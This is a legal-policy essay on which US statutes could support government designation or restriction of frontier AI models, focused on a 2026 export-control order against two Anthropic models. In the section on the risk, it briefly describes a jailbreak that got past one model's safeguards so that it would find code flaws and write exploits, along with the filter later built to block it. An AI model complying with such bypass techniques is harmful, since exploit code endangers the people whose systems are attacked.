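An agency might try to avoid the doctrine by acting against one model at a time. In a 2024 article, Todd Phillips and Beau Baumann argued that the doctrine should apply only to rulemaking. They think an enforcement case is necessarily less major, because the agency proceeds one case at a time, under existing precedent and court supervision. Capozzi, Missouri's solicitor general, replies that judges consider the whole power an agency claims. The 1897 case began as an action against particular railroads, but the Court asked whether the Commission could set rates at all. In *Tesla v. NLRB* (2023), a dispute over union T-shirts at one carmaker, the Fifth Circuit relied partly on the doctrine because the labor board's reasoning would have made all company uniforms presumptively unlawful.

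Capozzi has the stronger argument, and *West Virginia* supports it. Phillips and Baumann concede that if the doctrine covered only rules, agencies would have a reason to skip notice and comment and issue orders instead. Capozzi's older precedents are less convincing, and he acknowledges that some of them may involve only a variant of the doctrine. In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), for instance, the State Department had refused a passport to a suspected Communist. The Court read the department's power narrowly mainly to protect the freedom to travel, rather than because of the economic or political importance of passports.

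The regulation of cryptocurrency is a recent parallel. In 2021 the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission told the House that only Congress could really deal with crypto exchanges. The Commission later sued individual companies, arguing that securities laws from the 1930s already covered digital assets. Those assets were worth about $1.1 trillion in August 2022, and one in five Americans had invested in, traded or used them. Capozzi thinks courts should demand clear authorization for such a theory. Judge Jed Rakoff refused to in *SEC v. Terraform Labs* (2023), reasoning that crypto was far less important than the energy or tobacco industries. That reasoning would be harder to apply to AI in 2026.

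The size of the question in a single-company case therefore depends on the agency's legal theory. The order against Anthropic looks small because, as Rozenshtein notes, the government reportedly had no plans in June 2026 to restrict other models with comparable abilities. But if its theory is that answering a foreigner's prompt is an export, that theory could apply to any American model with users abroad. An order based on facts specific to one model, such as the theft of its weights, would imply much less power.

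An order can also affect many people other than its recipient. The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. One American customer, Legion LegalTech, sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers under the export control statute (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026).

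Early legal commentary on the order focused on the ordinary meaning of the export rules. Rozenshtein found the government's authority plausible but its reach unclear. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called the legal backing "novel and uncertain", partly because an ordinary user never sees a model's weights or source code. Challengers have good reason to start with that meaning, because if the order fails on an ordinary reading, they do not need the major questions doctrine, which several justices might not apply to a national security statute anyway.

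### When others attach the consequence

The cost of a designation to developers can also grow after it is made. Suppose the department publishes its list of ten models in 2027 and imposes no requirements. In 2028 a state requires the developers of listed models to carry heavy insurance, and the federal government stops buying any listed model that has not passed an outside audit. Banks and hospitals then copy the audit requirement into their own contracts. By 2029 the list costs developers billions of dollars a year, although the department has not changed it.

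The list should still not count as a major question, because the department has claimed only the power to publish. The state uses its own power to make law, and the buyers use their freedom to choose what to buy. Brookings recommended a similar approach in 2023, in which governments would buy AI services only from companies that keep their voluntary safety commitments. It thought the Supreme Court would find it difficult to interfere with purchasing. If Congress attached a duty to the department's list, developers could hardly object that Congress had not authorized that duty.

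The answer changes if a second agency requires a permit to sell a listed model. Developers could then challenge that requirement, and the agency could not defend it by pointing to the list's modest origin. The answer also changes if an existing law imposes heavy duties on any product as soon as it is listed. The department then imposes those duties by listing a model, so a court should count their cost from the beginning.

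Critics see something like this in the June executive order. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes that the order rules out mandatory licensing but sets up a government benchmark that a mandatory system could use. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the voluntary program was in fact an involuntary approval system, and that the restriction on Anthropic and the limited release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 then showed this. Londoño calls it "a licensing system in disguise" and considers it worse in some ways than formal licensing, which he also opposes. Under a system set up by Congress, officials would at least have to publish their reasons and hear appeals.

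These critics describe the pressure on developers well, but a court would need to connect that pressure to a legal power. If a developer submits to a voluntary test because it fears an export order, the pressure comes from the export statute. A judge would have to ask whether the statute allows that order. If it doesn't, the government has much less to threaten with.

An agency can also raise the economic cost of its list by widening it. LawAI imagines a licensing statute that requires the Commerce Department to define frontier models by technical conditions and to update the definition as needed. The department uses a compute threshold for ten years, until developers learn to build leading models with little computing power, and then adds a capability test to cover them. Congress clearly authorized the license, but the department now applies it to a new and valuable class of products, using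 less objective criteria. LawAI thinks a court that favored deregulation might find that Congress had not clearly approved the change. The department could answer that Congress told it to update the conditions, and that this instruction would achieve little if the department could change only the compute threshold.

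## Which existing statutes could support a designation?

In 2026 the government used two kinds of general statutes against Anthropic, export control laws and defense procurement laws. It could also try other general statutes: the Defense Production Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the Federal Trade Commission Act, the Dodd-Frank Act or the laws on critical infrastructure. A statute may support a lighter consequence, such as a reporting duty, even if it could never be used to keep a model off the market.

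### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to get industry to produce what the military needed. In 1953 it let four of the Act's seven titles expire, including the powers to requisition property and to set prices and wages, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three titles that remain. Title I lets the president make companies accept government contracts and fill them ahead of other orders. Title III lets him offer loans, purchases and subsidies to increase supply. Title VII contains definitions and general provisions.

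The most important provision for AI is section 705, in Title VII. Its text, in the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the president require reports and records from any person and inspect premises and property, as far as is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the Act. According to a note in the U.S. Code, Congress added a sentence in 2003 confirming that the power covers "industry studies" of whether American industry can support the national defense. PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §4555* gives the maximum penalty for a willful violation as a $10,000 fine and a year in jail.

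President Biden relied on the Act in his October 2023 executive order on AI. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously endanger security, the economy or public health. The companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, what measures protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and capacity. The Commerce Department sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024, and in September it proposed a rule to make the reporting an ongoing requirement.

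Under the proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024), a training run of more than 10^26 operations would trigger the reporting duty. A cluster with a theoretical speed above 10^20 operations a second and network links faster than 300 gigabits a second would also trigger it. At full speed, a cluster at that threshold would take about 12 days to reach 10^26 operations. Each quarter, a developer would notify the department of any such activity planned for the next six months, and would then have 30 days to answer the department's questions. After its last large run, the developer would have to keep filing until it had reported seven quarters without such activity.

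The department estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that new respondents would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports. Even at $200 an hour, that comes to $1 million, so a developer could not use the scheme's direct cost to show that it raises a major question.

It is harder to say whether the reports had enough to do with defense production. The Act defines national defense to include military production, homeland security and "any directly related activity", as well as protecting critical infrastructure. The department reasoned that manufacturers of aircraft, missiles and satellites already use AI in their products and will need the most capable models to stay competitive. It concluded that the government had to know who was developing these models, whether they were reliable enough for military use, and whether an enemy could disable or steal them.

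This argument works well for questions about capacity, ownership and security. It is weaker for tests of whether a model could help amateurs build biological weapons. The department said such results would help it decide whether the defense industry needed investment to counteract the danger. That is a possible use of Title III, but probably not the main reason officials wanted the results.

A court would probably treat "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" as an express delegation that lets the president choose his questions within the Act's purposes. A developer would point out that most of the department's surveys cover topics such as employment, supply chains and production. Newsroom America lists a typical one from November 2026, which will ask roughly 500 companies what is holding back 3D printing in defense manufacturing. A permanent duty to report safety tests looks more like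 supervising a product than studying an industry. Writing for the Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains more broadly in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have used the Act under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense".

The government would still have the better case on reporting. Section 705 expressly mentions regulations and reports as well as studies, and military buyers need to know whether a model is safe to use. A court that doubted the questions about weapons tests could strike them and leave the rest.

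Critics of the 2023 order argued that Congress wrote the Act to increase production, not to police technology. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, Omaar (2024) objected to the compute thresholds. The proposal was open to that objection because it defined dual-use foundation models by their abilities but used only the number of operations as the trigger, so it would have covered a harmless model above 10^26 operations and missed a dangerous one below it. But the objection concerns the criterion rather than the department's power, and the department expected to update the numbers as technology advanced.

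AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as unfinished in November 2024. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day in office in January 2025, and the department never issued a final rule. The revocation did not affect section 705 or a 2012 order that delegates the president's power under that section to the department. The department could therefore revive most of the scheme without new legislation.

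Section 705 might also support government testing. If model weights are "property", running the model to see what it can do is arguably an inspection. But an inspection power does not let the government delay a release until the inspection is over.

To restrict sales, an agency would have to turn to Title I of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defense. Giving only approved customers access to a model is, loosely, an allocation. But to control civilian supply, the president must find that a material is "scarce and critical" and that the government cannot meet defense needs without badly disrupting the civilian market. These conditions are written for shortages. The chips that run a model may be scarce, but a developer can copy its weights at almost no cost. An agency that restricts a dangerous model is also worried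 that too many people will have it.

In April 2026, the House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 to approve a bill that would narrow Title I further. Under the bill, the president could use Title I to prioritize government orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency.

The Act also needs regular renewal, and it lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress then extended it to September 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). A stopgap funding bill moved the date to December 11 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026) and became law in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

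If Congress misses the new date, most of the Act will expire, including section 705. But under that section, the power to demand information lasts while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", so the government could argue that it may demand reports until December 2028. A developer would answer that the information must still serve to administer or enforce the Act, and that little would remain to administer once Titles I and III had lapsed.

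### Emergency powers over foreign interests

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the statute in the tariff case, allows much heavier consequences than section 705. The passage that the Supreme Court examined lets the president "prohibit" transactions and act "by means of instructions, licenses, or otherwise". A license requirement or a ban is therefore a normal use of IEEPA, though not of section 705. But the transaction must involve property in which a foreign country or citizen has "any interest".

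This language works best against foreign companies. If the president declares an emergency over a foreign developer's activities, he can freeze its American assets and forbid Americans to do business with it. He can also use the Act to cut off customers in a hostile country. Harvard Law Review notes that American sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud-based services, and access to a frontier model is a similar service.

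The Act may support reporting requirements too. In January 2024 the Commerce Department used it to propose that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

IEEPA is much harder to apply to an American model used by Americans. Courts have read the Act's phrase "any interest" broadly. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), the Seventh Circuit let the government freeze an Illinois charity's assets because foreigners benefited from its spending, even though the charity was the legal owner. The government might argue by analogy that foreign shareholders have an interest in everything a developer owns. SoftBank, a Japanese company, holds a large stake in OpenAI, so on that theory the president could regulate OpenAI's sales to American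 customers, along with most of America's largest companies. A court that refused to read a tariff power into IEEPA is unlikely to read in a general power over domestic business.

The threat must come mainly from abroad, so theft or misuse of a model by foreign hackers would count, but the risk of a model escaping its American developer's control probably would not.

Even where a foreign interest is clear, IEEPA's Berman Amendment bars the president from using the Act to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of "information or informational materials". Congress's examples include films, artworks and compact disks. In 2020 two federal judges blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok partly on this ground. The government had argued that it was regulating business transactions rather than videos, but the judges thought the restrictions would indirectly stop users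 from sharing information.

Whether a model is informational material depends partly on which part of it the government restricts. A model's outputs, such as an answer to a history question or a report for a foreign customer, look like information, while its weights look more like a machine part. The exemption reflects First Amendment values, and *Governing AI R&D* concludes that courts applying that amendment would probably protect text that people produce with a model, but not the weights.

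The Treasury Department, which administers most sanctions, limits the exemption to materials that already exist at the time of the transaction. This limit would instead favor weights over answers, because weights exist before a sale but a model writes its answer only after the customer asks. Since the limit comes from the department's regulations and not from the text of the exemption, a court would have to decide for itself after *Loper Bright* whether Congress meant to protect a newspaper but not an article written to order, though the department's long practice would have some influence. Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued over the June export order, raised the exemption in its complaint.

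An agency might also use Executive Order 13873, which President Trump issued under IEEPA in 2019 to protect the supply chain for information technology. It lets the Commerce Department prohibit transactions in technology from companies that a foreign adversary owns, controls or directs. In 2024 the department used it to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. The department could probably start a similar case against a model from a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek, though the developer would invoke IEEPA's exemption for informational materials. As the Harvard Law Review points out, the order is a poor fit for American models because it was meant to keep dangerous technology out of the country.

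The essay's other objection is that the Treasury office responsible for sanctions has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter, the notice the Commerce Department used to impose a license requirement on Anthropic without a public rule. This is less convincing, because IEEPA mentions "instructions", so the president could probably authorize something similar.

*Governing AI R&D* accepts that emergency powers may allow the government to restrict dangerous AI in a true emergency. But approval regulation is meant to work long before an emergency begins. IEEPA is badly suited to such a permanent scheme because the president would have to declare an emergency and keep renewing it.

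### Unfair practices

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". It applies to nearly every industry, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long applied it to new technology. If a developer advertises a safety test that it never ran, the FTC can sue for deception without deciding whether the model is dangerous.

A case about a dangerous model would have to rest on unfairness, and the FTC's best precedent is a cybersecurity case. Hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel company's computers three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole payment data from more than 600,000 customers. The company argued that Congress had not given the FTC power over data security. In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015), the Third Circuit held that careless security could be an unfair practice. The FTC could similarly sue a developer that released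 a model without safeguards, knowing it would help thieves steal from people's bank accounts.

Since 1994, however, the FTC Act has defined unfairness strictly. A practice must cause, or be likely to cause, "substantial injury to consumers" that they cannot reasonably avoid and that outweighs the benefits to them and to competition. A model's high score on a test of hacking ability would not be enough to show this. The FTC would need evidence that the release itself was likely to hurt people, and it would have to weigh that harm against the benefits of the model's other uses. The Act also prevents the FTC from relying mainly on public policy, so it could not rest its case on a general argument that frontier models need more supervision.

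The FTC's case against Rytr, which makes an AI writing tool, shows how contested this theory is. In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr of unfairness because customers could use its tool to generate detailed fake reviews. Rytr settled, but two of the five commissioners dissented, objecting to liability for a tool that others might misuse. The FTC set the order aside in December 2025, after the administration told it to reconsider cases that might burden AI innovation. The FTC's next leaders could change course again, but a court would notice the inconsistency.

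The FTC could avoid arguing each case separately by issuing a rule. Section 18 of the Act lets it "define with specificity" which practices are unfair or deceptive, and the word "define" helps the agency after *Loper Bright*. A rule might treat releasing a model above some level of capability without testing as an unfair practice. But the FTC could define only practices that meet the 1994 test, and Congress has made these rules unusually slow to write. The FTC must publish an advance notice as well as the usual proposal, and hold a hearing at which interested parties may cross-examine witnesses on disputed facts. It must also have reason to believe that the practice is "prevalent", which is awkward when only a handful of companies make frontier models.

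In 2024 the FTC tried a shorter route for rules on unfair competition, relying on a general rulemaking clause to ban most noncompete agreements, which stop workers from joining a rival. A federal judge in Texas set the ban aside that August, holding that the clause did not authorize it, and the FTC dropped its appeal in 2025. An AI rule based on that clause would face the same objection and a major questions challenge.

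Even if the FTC won a lawsuit against a developer, it might not be able to supervise the developer closely. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit threw out an order that required a medical laboratory to maintain a "reasonable" data security program, because the order was too vague to enforce. An order that required only that a developer make its model "reasonably safe" would have the same defect, so the FTC would have to list specific steps.

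Section 6(b) of the Act lets the FTC order companies to file "annual or special reports" and answer written questions about their business, without first accusing them of anything. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Anthropic, OpenAI and three large technology companies investing in AI, asking about their partnerships. In September 2025 it asked seven companies about chatbots that act as companions. The FTC could probably send yearly questions to the developer of every model on a list of frontier models. Unlike section 705 of the Defense Production Act, section 6(b) has no expiration date.

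### Is an AI developer a financial company?

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress wanted regulators to supervise nonbank companies that could damage the financial system. Under section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators led by the Treasury Secretary, can designate a "nonbank financial company". The Federal Reserve then supervises the company and sets stricter standards for it.

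The test of risk is broad. The Council may act if the "nature, scope, size, scale, concentration, interconnectedness, or mix" of a company's activities could threaten financial stability. If most large banks used one developer's model for trading or fraud detection, that developer might well meet this test, because an error in the model could affect all those banks at once.

But the Council may apply this test only to a company "predominantly engaged in financial activities". The Act requires at least 85% of the company's revenue or assets to come from, or relate to, activities that banking law treats as financial. Suppose a developer earns $40 billion a year, $6 billion of it from banks and investment funds. Even if all $6 billion counted as financial, which is doubtful for general-purpose software, that would be only 15% of its revenue. Its assets are mostly computers, software and cash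 from investors. The Federal Reserve can write rules on how to apply the definition, but it can't change the percentage.

The result would be different for a subsidiary that used a model to manage other people's money. Such a company could be predominantly financial, and the Council could designate it if it became important enough. But the Council would be designating an asset manager, and the parent could keep selling the model to everyone else.

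Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, when a bank hires an outside company to do certain work, such as bookkeeping or processing payments, bank regulators may examine that work as if the bank were doing it itself. If a model handled a bank's accounts, regulators could examine how it performed that task, but this would not give them the power to approve the model's general release.

### Is a model critical infrastructure?

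Federal law defines critical infrastructure as "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual", so vital that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health. Congress enacted this definition in 2001, and the word "virtual" makes it easier to apply to AI than most statutes of that age. If hospitals, banks and government offices came to depend on one model, losing it for a week could do serious national harm.

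But the definition is based on the harm from losing a system, while most proposals to designate frontier models are about the harm from using one. A new model that could design a pathogen, but which nobody outside the company had used, would fall outside the definition because losing it would do little harm. An older and much less capable model might qualify if enough hospitals relied on it. An agency using this definition would therefore tend to choose models based on how widely they are used rather than how dangerous they are.

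The definition also gives no agency general power over what it covers. The government mostly offers infrastructure owners advice, information and voluntary help with security, and any binding duties must come from another statute. A 2013 executive order directed the Secretary of Homeland Security to list infrastructure where a cyberattack could have catastrophic effects, but barred the secretary from including commercial information technology products or consumer information technology services. A model sold to the public would probably have fallen under that exclusion.

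An agency would have stronger support in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which requires "covered entities" to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Congress expressly delegated to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency the power to decide by rule which entities in the critical infrastructure sectors are covered, and information technology is one of those sectors. The agency's 2024 proposal would have included most large companies in those sectors, and a leading AI developer would easily qualify.

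However, the duty applies only to incidents that a covered entity itself experiences. If a rule covered a developer and thieves broke into its network and stole its model weights, the developer would have to report the theft. But if someone used the model to attack a hospital, the hospital would be the victim, and the developer might have nothing to report. The law also does not require capability tests or let the agency delay a release.

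Agencies that regulate particular kinds of infrastructure have stronger powers, but mainly over its operators. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, for example, can approve mandatory reliability standards, including cybersecurity standards, for "users, owners and operators" of the main electricity grid. It could probably approve a standard restricting how power companies use AI models to control their equipment. An AI developer with a huge data center might also count as a "user" of the grid. The Commission could then require the data center not to destabilize the electricity supply, but it would have no authority over the models trained there.

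### Clear powers and arguable ones

In the table, a use of a statute is "clear" if it follows from the statute's words and established practice, and "arguable" if an agency would need to win a disputed point in court.

| Statute | Words relied on | Clearly supports | Only arguably supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Reports "necessary or appropriate" to administer the Act | Surveys of developers' capacity, ownership and security | Regular reports on safety tests; government testing | Concerns supply for defense; due to expire on December 11, 2026 |
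| IEEPA | Property in which a foreigner has "any interest" | In a declared emergency, freezing a foreign developer's assets | Licenses for foreign access to American models; bans on foreign models | Exempts informational materials; does not reach purely domestic sales |
| FTC Act | "Unfair or deceptive acts or practices"; "annual or special reports" | Orders for information; cases over false safety claims | Cases or rules against releasing dangerous models without safeguards | Requires likely consumer injury; rulemaking is slow |
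| Dodd-Frank Act | "Predominantly engaged in financial activities" | Nothing for an ordinary AI developer | Supervision of a developer's financial subsidiary | The 85% test |
| Critical infrastructure laws | "Systems and assets, whether physical or virtual" | Security standards for grid operators that use AI | Incident reports from large developers, if the agency's rule covers them | The definition concerns loss of a system and carries no general power to regulate |

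## The export-control order on two Anthropic models in June 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to let any foreigner use two of its frontier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. As a result, most customers could use neither model for more than two weeks. The department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the main statute on exports of civilian technology with military uses. Unlike most general statutes, ECRA plainly allows the government to require a license. But it applies to exports, and it is doubtful that a company exports a model by letting someone abroad send it a question.

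### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. They are the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

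The order was an is-informed letter, issued through the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to American firms that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Lutnick's letter was not limited to particular customers. According to the copy quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic needed a license before any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person". That term covers almost everyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident, including tourists in the United States and some of Anthropic's own engineers. The order took effect immediately, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil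 penalties. Americans could still lawfully use both models, but Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners, so it shut off access for everyone.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. On June 18 a bipartisan group of four House members sent him twelve questions about his legal authority and his evidence, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026). Five days later an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government.

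On June 26, Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5 (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). The list included more than 100 American companies and government agencies (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). Fable 5 stayed under the order until June 30, when Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic restored access the next day.

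The withdrawal came with conditions. Reuters' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with officials on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if Anthropic didn't keep its commitments. The government thus gained commitments from the order that no federal statute requires developers to make.

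### Two accounts of the risk

Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models (Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)). David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave a fuller version of the government's case, which Rozenshtein summarizes. In Sacks's account, a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. He said that it could make a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive (S&P Global, 2026).

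Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a specific body of code and fix the flaws. The company later tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code that exploited one of the flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter, which blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases.

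These tests are Anthropic's own, but they are specific, and the government has published nothing comparable. If the results are right, restricting Fable 5 did little to keep this particular ability from foreign spies. Officials still had some reason for concern. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, and only safeguards separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5. A judge would probably not settle how serious the jailbreak was, because courts defer heavily to the executive branch on security risks. A challenger has a better chance arguing from the text of the two provisions Lutnick cited.

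### The two provisions

Section 4817 of ECRA requires the president to run an interagency process to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Officials must consider how far foreign countries have developed a technology and how controls would affect American research, and they must allow notice and comment. Subsection (b)(1) tells the Secretary of Commerce to set "appropriate controls" on exports of the technologies identified. The Secretary may use "interim controls", such as "by informing a person that a license is required", so the statute itself provides for the is-informed letter. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

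The other provision is a regulation, section 744.22(b), in BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. It lets BIS inform a company that it needs a license for "specific exports" because of an "unacceptable risk" that an item will end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries. Those countries are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus a group that includes Iran and North Korea.

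Lutnick probably cited both section 4817 and section 744.22 because each makes up for a weakness in the other. Section 4817 isn't limited to particular countries, but it requires officials to identify a technology through the interagency process. Section 744.22 has no such requirement and covers any item under the export regulations, but it requires a connection to particular foreign spies. Both apply only to an export, a reexport (from one foreign country to another) or a transfer within a foreign country.

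### Is a model "technology"?

ECRA defines technology as information, tangible or not, that is "necessary for the development, production or use" of an item. A model's weights fit this definition fairly well, since anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. Rozenshtein considers them the cleanest fit for export controls.

The order had a precedent in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule put new controls on closed-weight models with both civilian and military uses (JD Supra, 2025). Companies had until May 15 to comply, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS did not formally rescind it until November 16, 2026, as the law firm Wiley notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), although some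 commentators treat it as gone from May 2025. The control on weights was therefore still in the regulations in June 2026, but nobody enforced it and Lutnick did not rely on it.

The Diffusion Rule helps the government show that export law can cover part of a model. But the rule controlled weights, whereas Lutnick's letter required a license for the models themselves. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says this would be the first time the department had treated a model as controlled technology. It adds that Lutnick never identified the items that the models are supposedly necessary to develop, produce or use. The regulations do list "models" as a form that technology can take, but the word has appeared there alongside blueprints and diagrams since at least 1996, and it plainly means an engineer's model.

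The government would therefore probably succeed in defending the order as it applies to model weights, but would have a harder time defending anything broader. Controlling the weights alone would achieve little, because Anthropic's customers never received them.

### Is using a model an export?

Under the regulations, a company exports an item by sending or taking it out of the United States. It also makes a "deemed export" if it releases technology or source code to a foreigner inside the country. When a customer in Toronto types a question, Anthropic's servers run the model and send back an answer, but the weights stay on the servers.

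BIS addressed similar services in January 2009, when it advised that a company providing computing power over the internet is not making an export. It issued further opinions on cloud services in 2011 and 2014. As Wiley summarizes the bureau's position, a company may run software on an American server and let foreigners use it, as long as they cannot download it and do not receive its code or any controlled technology. All three opinions were still on the BIS website when Lutnick sent his letter. Harvard Law Review also cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because such access reveals nothing.

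A codified statement of policy in ECRA gives the government some support. It calls for regulating the release of emerging technologies to foreigners "regardless of the nature of the underlying transaction". Under that language, it should not matter whether a foreigner buys a copy of a model or subscribes to it. But the passage still requires a release, so the government has to explain what Anthropic released.

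The government could answer that access is as good as a release if it lets a rival reproduce the model through distillation, which means sending a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories copied its models' abilities this way. Harvard Law Review counters with a comparison to ordinary software. A determined engineer can often work backward from a program's machine-readable object code to something like its source code, yet giving a foreigner object code is not a deemed export. The comparison is good, and distillation is arguably further from a release because it produces a different model with different weights. It also takes an enormous number of questions, so it might justify a limit on how many one customer can ask, but Lutnick's order would have applied to a foreigner who asked only one.

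Rozenshtein suggests a stronger theory, that the model's outputs are themselves technology. A foreign user might get Fable 5 to write code that breaks into a particular kind of server. If the export regulations control tools for cyberattacks, that code could be information "necessary" to develop such a tool, and Anthropic has certainly released it by sending it to the user. This theory avoids the problem of the weights and fits the government's actual worry better than any theory about the model as a whole.

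Most outputs, such as a summary of a contract, aren't technology for a cyberattack, so the theory supports requiring a license for dangerous outputs but not for every use of the model. Rozenshtein points out that the government could justify a total ban only as a precaution, on the ground that Anthropic's filters did not work. But according to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Lutnick's letter also restricted the models by name and did not mention outputs, so government lawyers would be defending the order on grounds that Lutnick had not given.

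Congress has considered the same gap. On January 12, 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which covers foreigners' remote use of American technology, by 369 votes to 22 (Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, 2026). The bill adds "remote access" throughout ECRA next to exports, reexports and transfers. In one place it inserts the words after "the release", which suggests the drafters did not think a release already included remote access. The sponsor, Mike Lawler, told the House that under existing law "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items" (Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

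The Senate referred the bill to its Banking Committee. In late June, while the order on Anthropic was still in force, the advocacy group FDD Action was urging Congress to pass the bill (*H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

The bill is useful evidence for a challenger, but the department's own opinions are stronger, since they come from the agency that now takes the opposite view and companies have relied on them for years. One chamber's view in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018, and the House debate was mostly about Chinese companies renting American chips. Gabe Amo, a Democratic supporter of the bill, said more cautiously that existing law does not "explicitly" cover remote access, which lets the government argue that the bill only clarifies that law.

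BIS's later conduct supports the same conclusion. Its November 2026 rule targets Chinese companies that use American chips in other countries' data centers. One of its main provisions requires a license to export advanced chips that the exporter knows will go into a data center that sells large amounts of computing power to such a company. BIS attached this requirement to the shipment of the chips, which is an export under any reading of the term. Wiley thinks the rule narrows the old position on cloud services without entirely overturning it.

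The government's export-control authority was strongest over those of Anthropic's foreign employees who could open the weights, because letting them do so is probably a release of technology. But Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the order on Mythos 5 on June 26, four days before he lifted it for ordinary foreign customers, over whom his authority was weakest.

### Can an interim control come before the review?

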